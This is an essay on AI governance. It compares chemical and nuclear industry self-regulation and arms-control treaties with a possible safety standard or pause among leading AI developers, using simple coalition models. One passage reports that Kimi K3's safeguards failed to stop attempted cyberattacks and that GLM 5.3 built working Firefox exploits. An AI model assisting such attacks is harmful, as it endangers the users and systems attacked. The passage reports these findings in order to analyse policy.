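Trade associations tend to write environmental codes when citizens and governments think an industry is unsafe or cannot control itself, according to Nash, who has surveyed these codes. The American chemical industry was in this position in the 1980s. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

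In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. Its members, about 180 companies, produced most of the industry's output. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to show "ongoing reduction" of its waste, for example, but could do so by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had never expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

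In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members were larger and better known than non-members, as expected of firms with more to lose from a bad reputation, but they also polluted more than comparable firms. After the programme began, members cut their emissions no faster than before, while non-members cut theirs faster.

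Members improved significantly more slowly than non-members in some of the statistical models, but the gap is not significant in models that allow for lasting differences between firms. The evidence that the programme did harm is therefore weak, though there is stronger evidence that it did not speed up its members. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half in the period, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme might have helped by turning public attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The study leaves out accidents and worker safety, which the codes also covered.

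Four years into the programme, Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified collective action problems in it. The industry's large number of firms, 1,500, is only part of the explanation. Members were about a tenth of the firms but made most of the chemicals. The large companies that had the most to gain from a better reputation did join, as the argument about dominant firms predicts. But they could benefit from the programme's good name without changing much, because outsiders could not easily tell which members were making an effort.

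The association later tightened its rules. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's own account, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), cites a federal report that credits the research with a direct role in the reform. King concludes that successful programmes discipline their members with the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaigners, and that the better ones often use third parties to check compliance.

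### Hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the American utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. According to Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012), which compares nuclear power with banking, INPO's teams examine a plant's equipment, staff, procedures and management, and the chief executive receives the results in front of the company's own managers. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that every American reactor gets a review about every two years.

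Once a year, INPO's president shows the chief executives of all the utilities how each plant scored. One chief executive, in an interview with the political scientist Joseph Rees for his book on INPO, called this "management by embarrassment" and said that no chief executive wanted a low grade in front of the others. INPO at first sent its full reports to the whole industry, but its inspectors softened their language because the utilities feared the consequences of blunt criticism. INPO now gives each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, INPO's chief executive at the time of Taylor and Wolak's paper, thought this had made the inspections more candid, though it also meant the public could not read the reports.

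Embarrassment did not always work. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO found managers who would not enforce standards and a parent company, Philadelphia Electric, that gave little support for change. A year later, inspectors found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote the chief executive a stern letter and met the company's leaders, but the next inspection still found many faults. INPO then set up an industry panel that harshly criticised the senior managers. The company's board pushed them into early retirement, and their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

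INPO could not close a plant itself, but it could give its assessment of one to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to King and Lenox, it did this twice, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. A plant's INPO rating also affects its insurance premiums, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance at all. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, makes the owners of nuclear plants share the cost of a large accident at any one of them, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety.

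The utilities had another reason to care about each other's plants. Electricity can come from other sources, so another accident might have led the country to close every reactor. One utility's chief executive told the others that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banks, which know that governments consider them too important to close as a group and so have less reason to police one another.

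The industry's record improved. After Three Mile Island, the risk of an unplanned outage fell most at the plants with the worst records. Reactors produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and about 91 percent in 2010. But INPO was not solely responsible. Regulators also changed their rules, companies with many plants bought others and spread their methods, and new pricing schemes rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. Every operator belonged to INPO, so members cannot be compared with non-members, as they could in the chemical industry. Output is also only a rough guide to safety. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, disputed the regulator's claims of improvement and pointed to high-priority safety issues that had been open for nearly twenty years.

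### Did the number of firms make the difference?

Concentration in the US nuclear industry was low. In 1991, 101 utilities owned at least part of a nuclear plant. In 1999 there were 87, and the twelve largest held 54 percent of capacity. If those twelve were equal in size, and the other 75 were equal to each other, the HHI was about 270. By 2012 mergers had left ten utilities with more than 70 percent of capacity, and the largest, Exelon, produced about a fifth of the country's nuclear power. The HHI was still around 700, well below the level at which the European Commission usually has concerns about a merger. The number of companies that ran plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 in 2012.

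These mergers may have helped, since Taylor and Wolak list them among the causes of better performance. But they came too late to explain why INPO formed or survived its first years. The utilities in December 1979 were almost the same as in February, before the accident, when no such body existed, but they had come to believe that one company's mistake could ruin them all. Some members still challenged INPO during its first five years, according to the CSIS slides, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

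By the earlier formula, about 100 utilities and 1,500 chemical firms were both too many for a shared reputation alone to keep members honest. King and Lenox note that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, but they put more weight on other differences. INPO's inspections made *p* high and the regulator made *F* high, while both were low under Responsible Care. The cost of compliance, *c*, was also lower for the utilities. Most were local monopolies with regulated prices, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a rival, and regulators usually let it recover reasonable costs.

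That last advantage has shrunk. Many plants now sell electricity in wholesale markets, where prices briefly reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in Texas in 2011, compared with a running cost of about $15. Taylor and Wolak worry that an owner might keep an unsafe reactor running to earn those prices. AI developers face a similar temptation whenever they consider delaying a release. An INPO for AI would therefore need stronger penalties than the original to achieve the same result, even with far fewer members to watch.

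After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a White House commission discussed a body like INPO for offshore drilling, but the commission's co-chairman said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing AI developers have to a trade association for safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes advice on safety practices and funds outside research through an AI Safety Fund. On 28 March 2025 it announced that its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, but Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the members share, or whether any of them mostly receives information from the others.

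There is no public sign that the Forum's six members have accepted common safety thresholds, inspections, penalties or any limit on their speed, although by most measures of concentration they should be able to do a great deal together. Four of them, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, owned about 66 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The members also included four of the five leading American developers, and those four accounted for about 90 percent of the compute used by all five. The Forum, like Responsible Care, combines high coverage with light obligations. Felstead thinks the Forum suits general principles and some information sharing, but that direct agreements between developers would be better for binding commitments.

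The table sets the Forum beside the three older bodies.

| Body | Members or participants | Do firms gain by cheating? | Outside checks | Pressure on those who fall short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Over 2,000 people at meetings by 2001 | Rarely | None needed | Incompatible products | Many standards, agreed more slowly as business interests grew |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | About 180 companies | Yes | None required | Gentle persuasion | Members improved no faster than non-members |
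| INPO | All US nuclear operators; 101 owners in 1991 | Yes, but less under regulated prices | Regular inspections by INPO and peers | Embarrassment, insurance costs, the regulator | Large improvements, with several possible causes |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | 6 companies | Yes, for costly safety rules | None made public | None made public | Voluntary information sharing |

Developers might still follow parts of an AI safety standard without enforcement. If most of them report their safety tests in the same format, customers and governments will come to expect it, and a developer that uses a different one will have to explain why. Each developer also has its own reasons to protect its models from theft. A common reporting format or security practice could therefore spread the way internet protocols do, once developers agree on whose version to use. A rule that makes a developer delay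 a profitable model is more like a pollution limit, and developers would need to know that someone was checking whether their rivals complied.

Information sharing falls somewhere between the two. Every member benefits from hearing about a rival's near-miss, but the member that reports one may embarrass itself or reveal something about its technology. It can avoid this by keeping quiet and still learn from everyone else's reports. INPO sends inspectors to find faults so that it doesn't have to rely on plant owners to report them.

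The common safety standards of 2025 and 2026, including the White House accord, came from outside the Forum. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report on them, and Felstead credits these rules with raising safety practices in a coordinated way. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. SpaceXAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

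Five of the Forum's six members therefore accepted the code's safety chapter, along with one large developer from outside the Forum. The number of developers was about the same in both cases, but a regulator backed the code. Meta was still subject to the law after refusing to sign, so it gained much less by refusing than a developer would gain by staying out of a pause.

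## What does the record of arms control show?

Costly safety standards worked best when a regulator backed them. Rival states have no regulator over them, so an arms control treaty lasts only as long as its members choose to keep it. If concentration helps, treaties among a few powers, or among powers that held most of the world's stock of a weapon, should have been easier to reach and lasted longer. Treaties between two powers did well during the Cold War, but most have since ended. How easily rivals could check on one another explains more of the record than the number of parties does.

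### Counting successes

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, lists 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Hindu bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster bombs. It counts an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used, even without a written treaty and despite a few violations. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals so seldom agree at all. It counts a deal as made when the side that could arm holds back and neither side turns to war or an arms race, and it tries to explain which weapons such deals cover and how the parties monitor them.

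Arms control did better, by CNAS's ratings, when there were fewer great powers. Six of the 12 attempts between 1868 and the Second World War, when several great powers competed, failed or were short-lived. Only one of the 20 Cold War attempts failed outright, a set of rules on where armies could lay land mines, and three more collapsed after the Cold War ended. CNAS considers having only two great powers a major reason for this success.

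The comparison is biased in favor of the Cold War agreements, because they were never tested by a war between the great powers. Four of the six earlier failures were rules for fighting, such as limits on submarine attacks and on bombing cities, and they broke down in wartime.

The Cold War agreements with the fewest parties did not outlast the larger ones either. Five of the 20 were between the United States and the Soviet Union alone, and CNAS rates all five as successful at the time. But the treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles later collapsed, the limits on long-range nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and CNAS describes the informal restraint on anti-satellite weapons as under threat. Only the restraint on neutron bombs, which kill people but leave buildings largely undamaged, has held without trouble. The much larger treaties that keep weapons out of Antarctica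 and nuclear weapons out of orbit and off the seabed are still in force.

Those larger treaties, however, were easier to keep because they required little of their members. No country had a missile base on the seabed to give up, for example. Among treaties that limited weapons the great powers already had or were building in quantity, those with fewer members seem to have done better. The two-party treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles each lasted about 30 years, and the five-power naval limits lasted 14 years. A treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in 1990, lost Russia's participation in 2007. But these are only four treaties, and both of the long-lived ones began in the Cold War, so we can't separate the effect of having few members from that of the period.

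A list of arms control attempts also leaves out rivals who never tried. Coe and Vaynman study the rivalries between Iraq and the United States after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the two Cold War superpowers. These three rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, and in all three most arming went on without agreed limits.

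### Why rivals refuse inspectors

An arms race costs both sides money and may leave neither stronger relative to the other. The usual explanation for the lack of arms control agreements is that each side fears secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors could remove this fear if a state let them look everywhere. States refuse because the inspectors would also learn where they are weak.

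In their model, one state could arm and the other watches it. Arming costs *k* per period, succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and would bring the state a gain of *G* over what it would get if caught and punished. The deal saves the two sides *S* in total, which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. A successful effort to arm becomes obvious, and the watching state detects an unfinished one with probability τ. If one ignores the discount on future gains, cheating doesn't pay when

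[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain after paying for the weapons. If *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and λ is 10 percent, the watching state has to detect at least a third of unfinished efforts. If arming succeeds twice as fast, so that λ is 20 percent, it has to detect about 88 percent.

Closer monitoring raises τ, but it also gives the watching state information it could use in an attack or an arms race. Past some level of openness, that state would gain more by exploiting that information than by keeping the deal. A deal is therefore possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating is less than the monitoring that would endanger the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

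The risk of exposing secrets to inspectors can defeat an agreement between even two parties. The problem may be worse for larger groups, since each member of a five-party treaty with mutual inspections would expose its secrets to four others.

In one extreme case, Iraq had suspended its programmes to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspections may have threatened Saddam Hussein's security, since the office that had concealed the weapons also guarded him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. An AI developer that turned away outside evaluators might be hiding a breach or just protecting its methods, and its rivals would struggle to tell which.

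The superpowers' negotiations are a better test of whether the number of parties matters, because that number never changed. In 1964 they failed to agree on a freeze of their long-range weapons, but in 1972 they signed a similar agreement, SALT I. Coe and Vaynman explain the change by the arrival of spy satellites that could count missile silos. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed between 1980 and 1983 and succeeded in 1987. These missiles were on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss, so the Americans at first demanded inspections at any time and place, but later realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own factories. The treaty included intrusive but limited inspections, with a sensor at one production site that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

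Other things changed besides monitoring. The Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it there, but by 1972 it had more land-based missiles than the United States. This growing equality would also have lowered the Herfindahl index (HHI) for long-range missiles over that period, so agreement became possible as concentration fell. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles.

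AI would be harder to monitor than missiles. CNAS, writing mainly about military AI, notes that a state could update its software as soon as inspectors left, far faster than it could build a missile. In the model, this means a high λ, which requires near-certain detection. CNAS suggests that states could restrict computing hardware instead, if they could observe or track it. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether each side has complied, much as Fides did for the cartonboard makers. Both sides would have to trust the monitor not to leak, and Iraq had reason to distrust its monitors.

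### Five navies

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is numerically the closest historical match to an agreement among the leading AI developers. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy had nearly all of the world's modern battleships. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of these ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. These limits give an HHI of about 2,420, close to the 2,220 for the compute used by the five leading American developers.

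The five powers wanted to avoid a costly shipbuilding race, and they could check compliance without inspectors. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and measuring their guns.

The great powers also discussed limits on armies and aircraft but agreed on none. A factory that made passenger planes could quickly switch to bombers, and any country with conscription could expand its army fast. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general problem that states want to restrain a military technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses. AI chips raise the same problem because they can train a dangerous model or run a harmless one.

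Inspectors could have checked armies and aircraft, as they had in Germany after the First World War, and France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because its stocks of weapons were so low that inspections would have shown France, among others, that Britain could hardly keep its promise to defend it. The United States worried that Japan would learn about American defences in the Philippines. The main powers were the same for ships as for planes, so the number of powers can't explain why they limited only ships.

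The naval treaty also lost support as its members tried to extend it. In 1930 they negotiated limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well, but only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted them. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the breakdown to political changes in Germany and Japan. Many Japanese naval officers also resented the ratios because they wanted parity, and the treaty held Japan to 60 percent of the American or British tonnage. A pause in AI development would similarly fix each developer's rank, which suits the leader better than a rival that expects to overtake it.

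CNAS calls the treaty's naval limits short-lived. Coe and Vaynman consider them the most successful arms control attempt of the period, because they held down spending on large warships for over a decade, even though the powers kept arming in other ways.

### Two superpowers and everyone else

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons from 1972 to 2026, with some gaps between treaties. New START, the last of these treaties, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, and Good Authority's *Good to Know* notes that no replacement was in place.

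Nuclear weapons were still highly concentrated at the time. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the two countries had about 83 percent of the world's 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, and that Russia alone had around 4,400. The HHI for warheads was therefore about 3,500, nearly twice the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Anyone forecasting from the index would have been optimistic about a new treaty.

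Much of the trouble with these treaties came from countries outside them, some of which had few nuclear weapons or none. When the United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the treaty on missile defences, it cited missiles from North Korea and Iran, neither of which had tested a nuclear weapon. From 2007 Russia complained that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not bind China, and American strategists had similar worries. Russia also broke that treaty by testing banned missiles, and the United States left it in 2019.

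China now complicates the limits on long-range weapons in the same way. It has about 620 warheads, or 6 percent of the usable total, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. CNAS attributes the long cooperation between Washington and Moscow to their large lead over other countries, and predicted that China's build-up could end it. The two countries' lead over outsiders was therefore a better warning sign than the HHI.

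China is only part of the explanation. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States also objected that the treaty omitted Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and that President Trump said in January he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese. Russia had already suspended its participation in New START in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the limits informally for another year, but Washington never formally replied.

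The countries also disagree about who should cut first. China said in February that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage and that the two larger powers should reduce their arsenals first. Small arsenals are also harder to monitor without compromising security, as Weisiger points out in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, presumably because an enemy that located the weapons could destroy a larger share of them. A developer with a single important secret could have a similar worry about evaluators.

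In November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals, although Xi Jinping's remarks left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts first. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they set no timetable for the dialogue. On the morning of the summit, Trump said that when he asked the Chinese to stop building weapons, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own.

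A treaty's duration can make it look more successful than it was. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington avoids confronting cheats to protect the arms control process and goes on complying long after its opponents have stopped. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles partly fits this description. Russia's tests of banned missiles came to light in 2012, but the United States did not formally accuse it until 2014 and stayed in the treaty for another five years.

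### Seven suppliers

The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls the ingredients of a weapon rather than the weapon itself. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, showing that a country could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The next year seven exporting countries, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. According to the group's history in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), circulated by the International Atomic Energy Agency, these meetings brought together the major suppliers.

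The group published its guidelines in 1978 but did not act together again until 1991, after evidence emerged that a country in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought ordinary industrial equipment for a secret weapons programme. In 1992 the members extended their controls to this kind of dual-use equipment. They also agreed that, except for the recognised nuclear powers, they would sell nuclear technology only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under international safeguards. Members began to tell one another when they refused a sale of dual-use equipment, and promised not to approve the same sale without first consulting the country that had refused it, which made it harder for a buyer to play one supplier off against another.

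The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) reported having 48 member governments in May 2026. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government decides on its own exports. New members must accept the guidelines in full and need the consent of every existing member, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Researchers at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation report that India and Pakistan have applied and failed because they are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

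The group has probably lasted because most of what it requires is in its members' own interest. CNAS calls some export-control groups "security cartels", whose members have a weapon and agree not to help others get it. A member that sells to a doubtful customer gains some revenue but may then face another nuclear-armed state. Cheating is therefore less tempting than under a treaty that makes states give up their own weapons. CNAS finds that such controls work only while outsiders struggle to make the technology themselves. Controls on missile technology have worked less well because drones spread so quickly.

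An agreement to control AI chips could have the same advantage over a pause, because suppliers could slow outsiders down without slowing themselves. But the agreement would not slow the race among its members. CNAS warns that countries cut off from a vital technology work harder to build their own, which could eventually erode the members' control.

### Few producers and a substitute

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Although it is an environmental treaty, it is relevant here because few companies made CFCs. DuPont, the largest, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. Governments could control CFCs by dealing with these producers instead of with every consumer of products containing them.

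Concentration alone did not produce the agreement, because the same companies had resisted regulation for years. By the late 1980s the scientific evidence was stronger and DuPont expected to be able to sell substitutes. If every country phased out CFCs together, the companies that developed substitutes would not lose customers to cheaper CFC producers, and they might even gain.

The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later stopped selling to them, so a country that stayed out could not expect to take over the trade that members gave up. From 1990, richer members paid into a fund to help developing countries switch away from CFCs, and these countries had extra time to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty.

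Scientists can monitor compliance with the ban on CFCs by measuring the air, without entering a factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising, and other researchers soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Monitoring from outside was enough to expose a large violation, and it revealed no military or commercial secrets.

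The Montreal Protocol grew deeper over time, which is unusual. Its members first planned to halve their use of CFCs, and within three years they had agreed to eliminate them. Downs and colleagues' argument that deep agreements need strong enforcement still applies, but substitutes made compliance cheaper and cheating less tempting. AI developers have no obvious substitute for a more capable model. The closest equivalent might be a safer training method that gave up little capability. If one existed, a standard requiring it would be much easier to keep than a pause.

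The table compares the four cases.

| Agreement | Parties | Share of the capability | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 5 | Nearly all modern battleships | 1922–1936 | Japan left |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian limits on long-range nuclear weapons | 2 | 83% of usable warheads in 2026 | 1972–2026, with gaps | Expired with no successor |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7, now 48 | The major suppliers | Since 1975, inactive 1978–1991 | Still operating |
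| Montreal Protocol | 11 needed to start, now all UN members | Two-thirds of consumption needed to start | In force since 1989 | Still in force |

The agreements with the most members have survived, while the two smallest have ended. Four cases chosen for their differences can't show that large groups last longer, but they suggest why some can. The suppliers' group and the Montreal Protocol each began with the countries that mattered most and gave others a reason to join, such as a say in the rules, access to trade or money. The naval and nuclear treaties offered nothing to a country that wanted to catch up. Countries that joined later strengthened the suppliers' group and the Montreal Protocol, while the nuclear treaties weakened as the arsenals of countries outside them grew.

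### Counting heads and shares

Treaty drafters have to decide how many countries must ratify before any of them is bound. This threshold lets a country promise to act only if enough others do, which solves part of the problem a developer faces when it considers slowing down alone. Several treaties set the threshold as both a number of countries and a share of the relevant activity.

| Treaty | Countries needed | Share needed | Agreed | In force |
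|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 | Two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals | 1987 | 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 | 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 1997 | 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 | 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions | 2015 | 2016 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named countries | None | 1996 | Not in force |

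The minimum share of emissions keeps dozens of countries with tiny emissions from bringing a climate treaty into force without changing much. The minimum number of countries keeps a few large ones from doing it alone, since the others might then not regard the rules as theirs.

The share condition also determines who has a veto. If a treaty needs a share *q*, any group of countries with more than 1 − *q* can block it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries, blocking took more than 45 percent. The United States had 36 percent of the relevant emissions and Russia 17 percent, so neither could block the treaty alone, but together they could. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the countries that ratified reached only 44 percent, so the treaty depended on Russia, which gave Russia a great deal of bargaining power. In 2004 the European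 Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified the treaty later that year.

The Paris Agreement could take effect only after countries producing at least 55 percent of global emissions had joined, yet it did so in less than a year. Its members set their own targets, so joining required little of them. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026, and the agreement has continued without it. High participation in Paris is therefore weaker evidence of cooperation than high participation in the Montreal Protocol, whose members had to give up a product.

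The test-ban treaty has the strictest condition for taking effect. All 44 listed countries that had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations must ratify it, so each has a veto. Nine ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even if each country independently had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be about 10 percent, compared with 77 percent for a group of five.

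Most nuclear powers have stopped testing, and CNAS rates the test bans as generally successful, with some exceptions. Countries may have their own reasons for restraint, and may also expect that if they resumed testing, others would too. But this informal arrangement has no agreed way to settle disputes, and the United States now accuses China of having resumed tests.

AI developers could use a similar condition for a pause, based on their shares of compute. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used about 74 percent of the compute of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. If a pause took effect once three developers with at least two-thirds of that compute had agreed to it, those three could start it, and neither Meta nor SpaceXAI could block it. None of the three would have to pause alone, but Meta and SpaceXAI could keep developing their models and catch up. Requiring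 all five to agree would prevent that, but any one of them could then block the pause.

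## How many developers must agree?

Whether a pause can start with three of the five leading American developers or needs all five depends partly on where the danger comes from, because risks from several developers can add up in different ways.

### The lowest dike

In a 1983 article on public goods, the economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main ways that individual efforts combine to provide a good. On his imaginary island of Anarchia, each citizen builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest dike, so its height determines how safe everyone is. Other goods depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, or only on the single best effort. For example, a city under missile attack is safe if one of its batteries hits the missile.

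Misuse of AI resembles the dikes, since a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will look for the capable model with the weakest safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, reports that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Even if American developers refused every such request, an attacker could still download GLM 5.3.

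A standard against misuse therefore has to cover every developer with a capable model, in any country. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei likewise wrote that mandatory safety tests would have to be global to be effective, which would mean getting even the Chinese Communist Party to agree.

The risk of an accident is closer to the sum of the developers' individual risks. Suppose each of five developers has a 2 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe by accident, and a shared standard would cut that to 0.2 percent. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 9.6 percent when nobody adopts the standard, 2.8 percent when four developers do and 1 percent when all five do. Each adopter lowers the risk by a little under two points, so an agreement among four is well worth having. If the risk depended only on the most reckless developer, it would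 stay at 2 percent until the fifth one joined. Developers differ in size, so the members' share of the dangerous activity (their coverage) is a better guide for accidents than their number.

Some dangers may begin only above a certain level of capability, such as the point at which an AI can build its successors without human help. The leading developer would reach that level first, so it can postpone the danger alone, but only until the runner-up reaches it too. Its restraint may do little to slow its rivals, and in Gan's model that restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

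Some safety research needs no agreement between developers. If one developer finds a reliable way to keep models under control and publishes it, everyone can use it. But each developer may wait for another to fund the work.

### The smallest group worth joining

Even when partial coverage helps, each member has to gain enough to justify the cost. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, asked in 1973 how many people must act together before each of them comes out ahead, assuming everyone else carries on as before. Suppose that holding back costs a developer 10 and brings a benefit of 3 to every developer, including itself. A developer that holds back alone loses 7. In a group of *k* members, each one gains

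3*k* − 10,

which is −1 for three members and 2 for four. Four developers must join before the agreement is worthwhile for any of them.

The number of developers needed depends on how much each gives up by holding back. If each gave up 5, two members would be enough, since each would gain 6. A shared standard that requires little sacrifice can therefore start with a pair of developers, while a deep pause needs most of the field.

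The number of developers that must agree also depends on their relative sizes. With five equal developers, each gains 15 if all hold back and loses 10 by holding back. If the danger is proportional to total compute, a group breaks even when it controls 10/15, or two-thirds, of that compute. With equal shares, that takes four of the five developers. With the actual shares of the five American developers, three are enough, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic control about 74 percent of the compute. The largest two control less than two-thirds. This assumes that every developer loses the same amount by holding back, though the largest would probably lose more.

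Consolidation helps less than one might expect. If the five equal developers merged into three, any two of them would only break even, so all three would have to join. The agreement would need three developers instead of four of the five, but any one of the three could block it.

### Why voluntary groups stay small

A developer outside the group of four gets the benefit of 12 and gives up nothing, while each member nets 2. If it joined, each of the five would net 5, so it prefers to stay out.

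Claude d'Aspremont and three colleagues studied this kind of problem in 1983, for cartels that keep prices high while outsiders sell at the same price. They called a cartel stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, and proved that at least one stable cartel exists whenever the number of firms is finite. The group of four in Schelling's example is stable in this sense, whether the field has five developers or fifty. If a member leaves, the other three would each lose 1 by carrying on, so they stop, and the one that left gets 0 instead of 2.

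Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applied the idea to environmental agreements in 1994, allowing each country to choose how much to do. His approach carries over to a slowdown. Suppose each unit of slowing, by anyone, is worth 1 to every developer, and slowing by *q* units costs a developer *q*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A developer acting for itself slows by one unit. Members of a group of *k* count the benefit to all *k* of them, so each slows by *k* units. With five developers, the results are:

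| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 4 | 9 | 16.5 | 17 |
| 5 | 12.5 | – | 25 |

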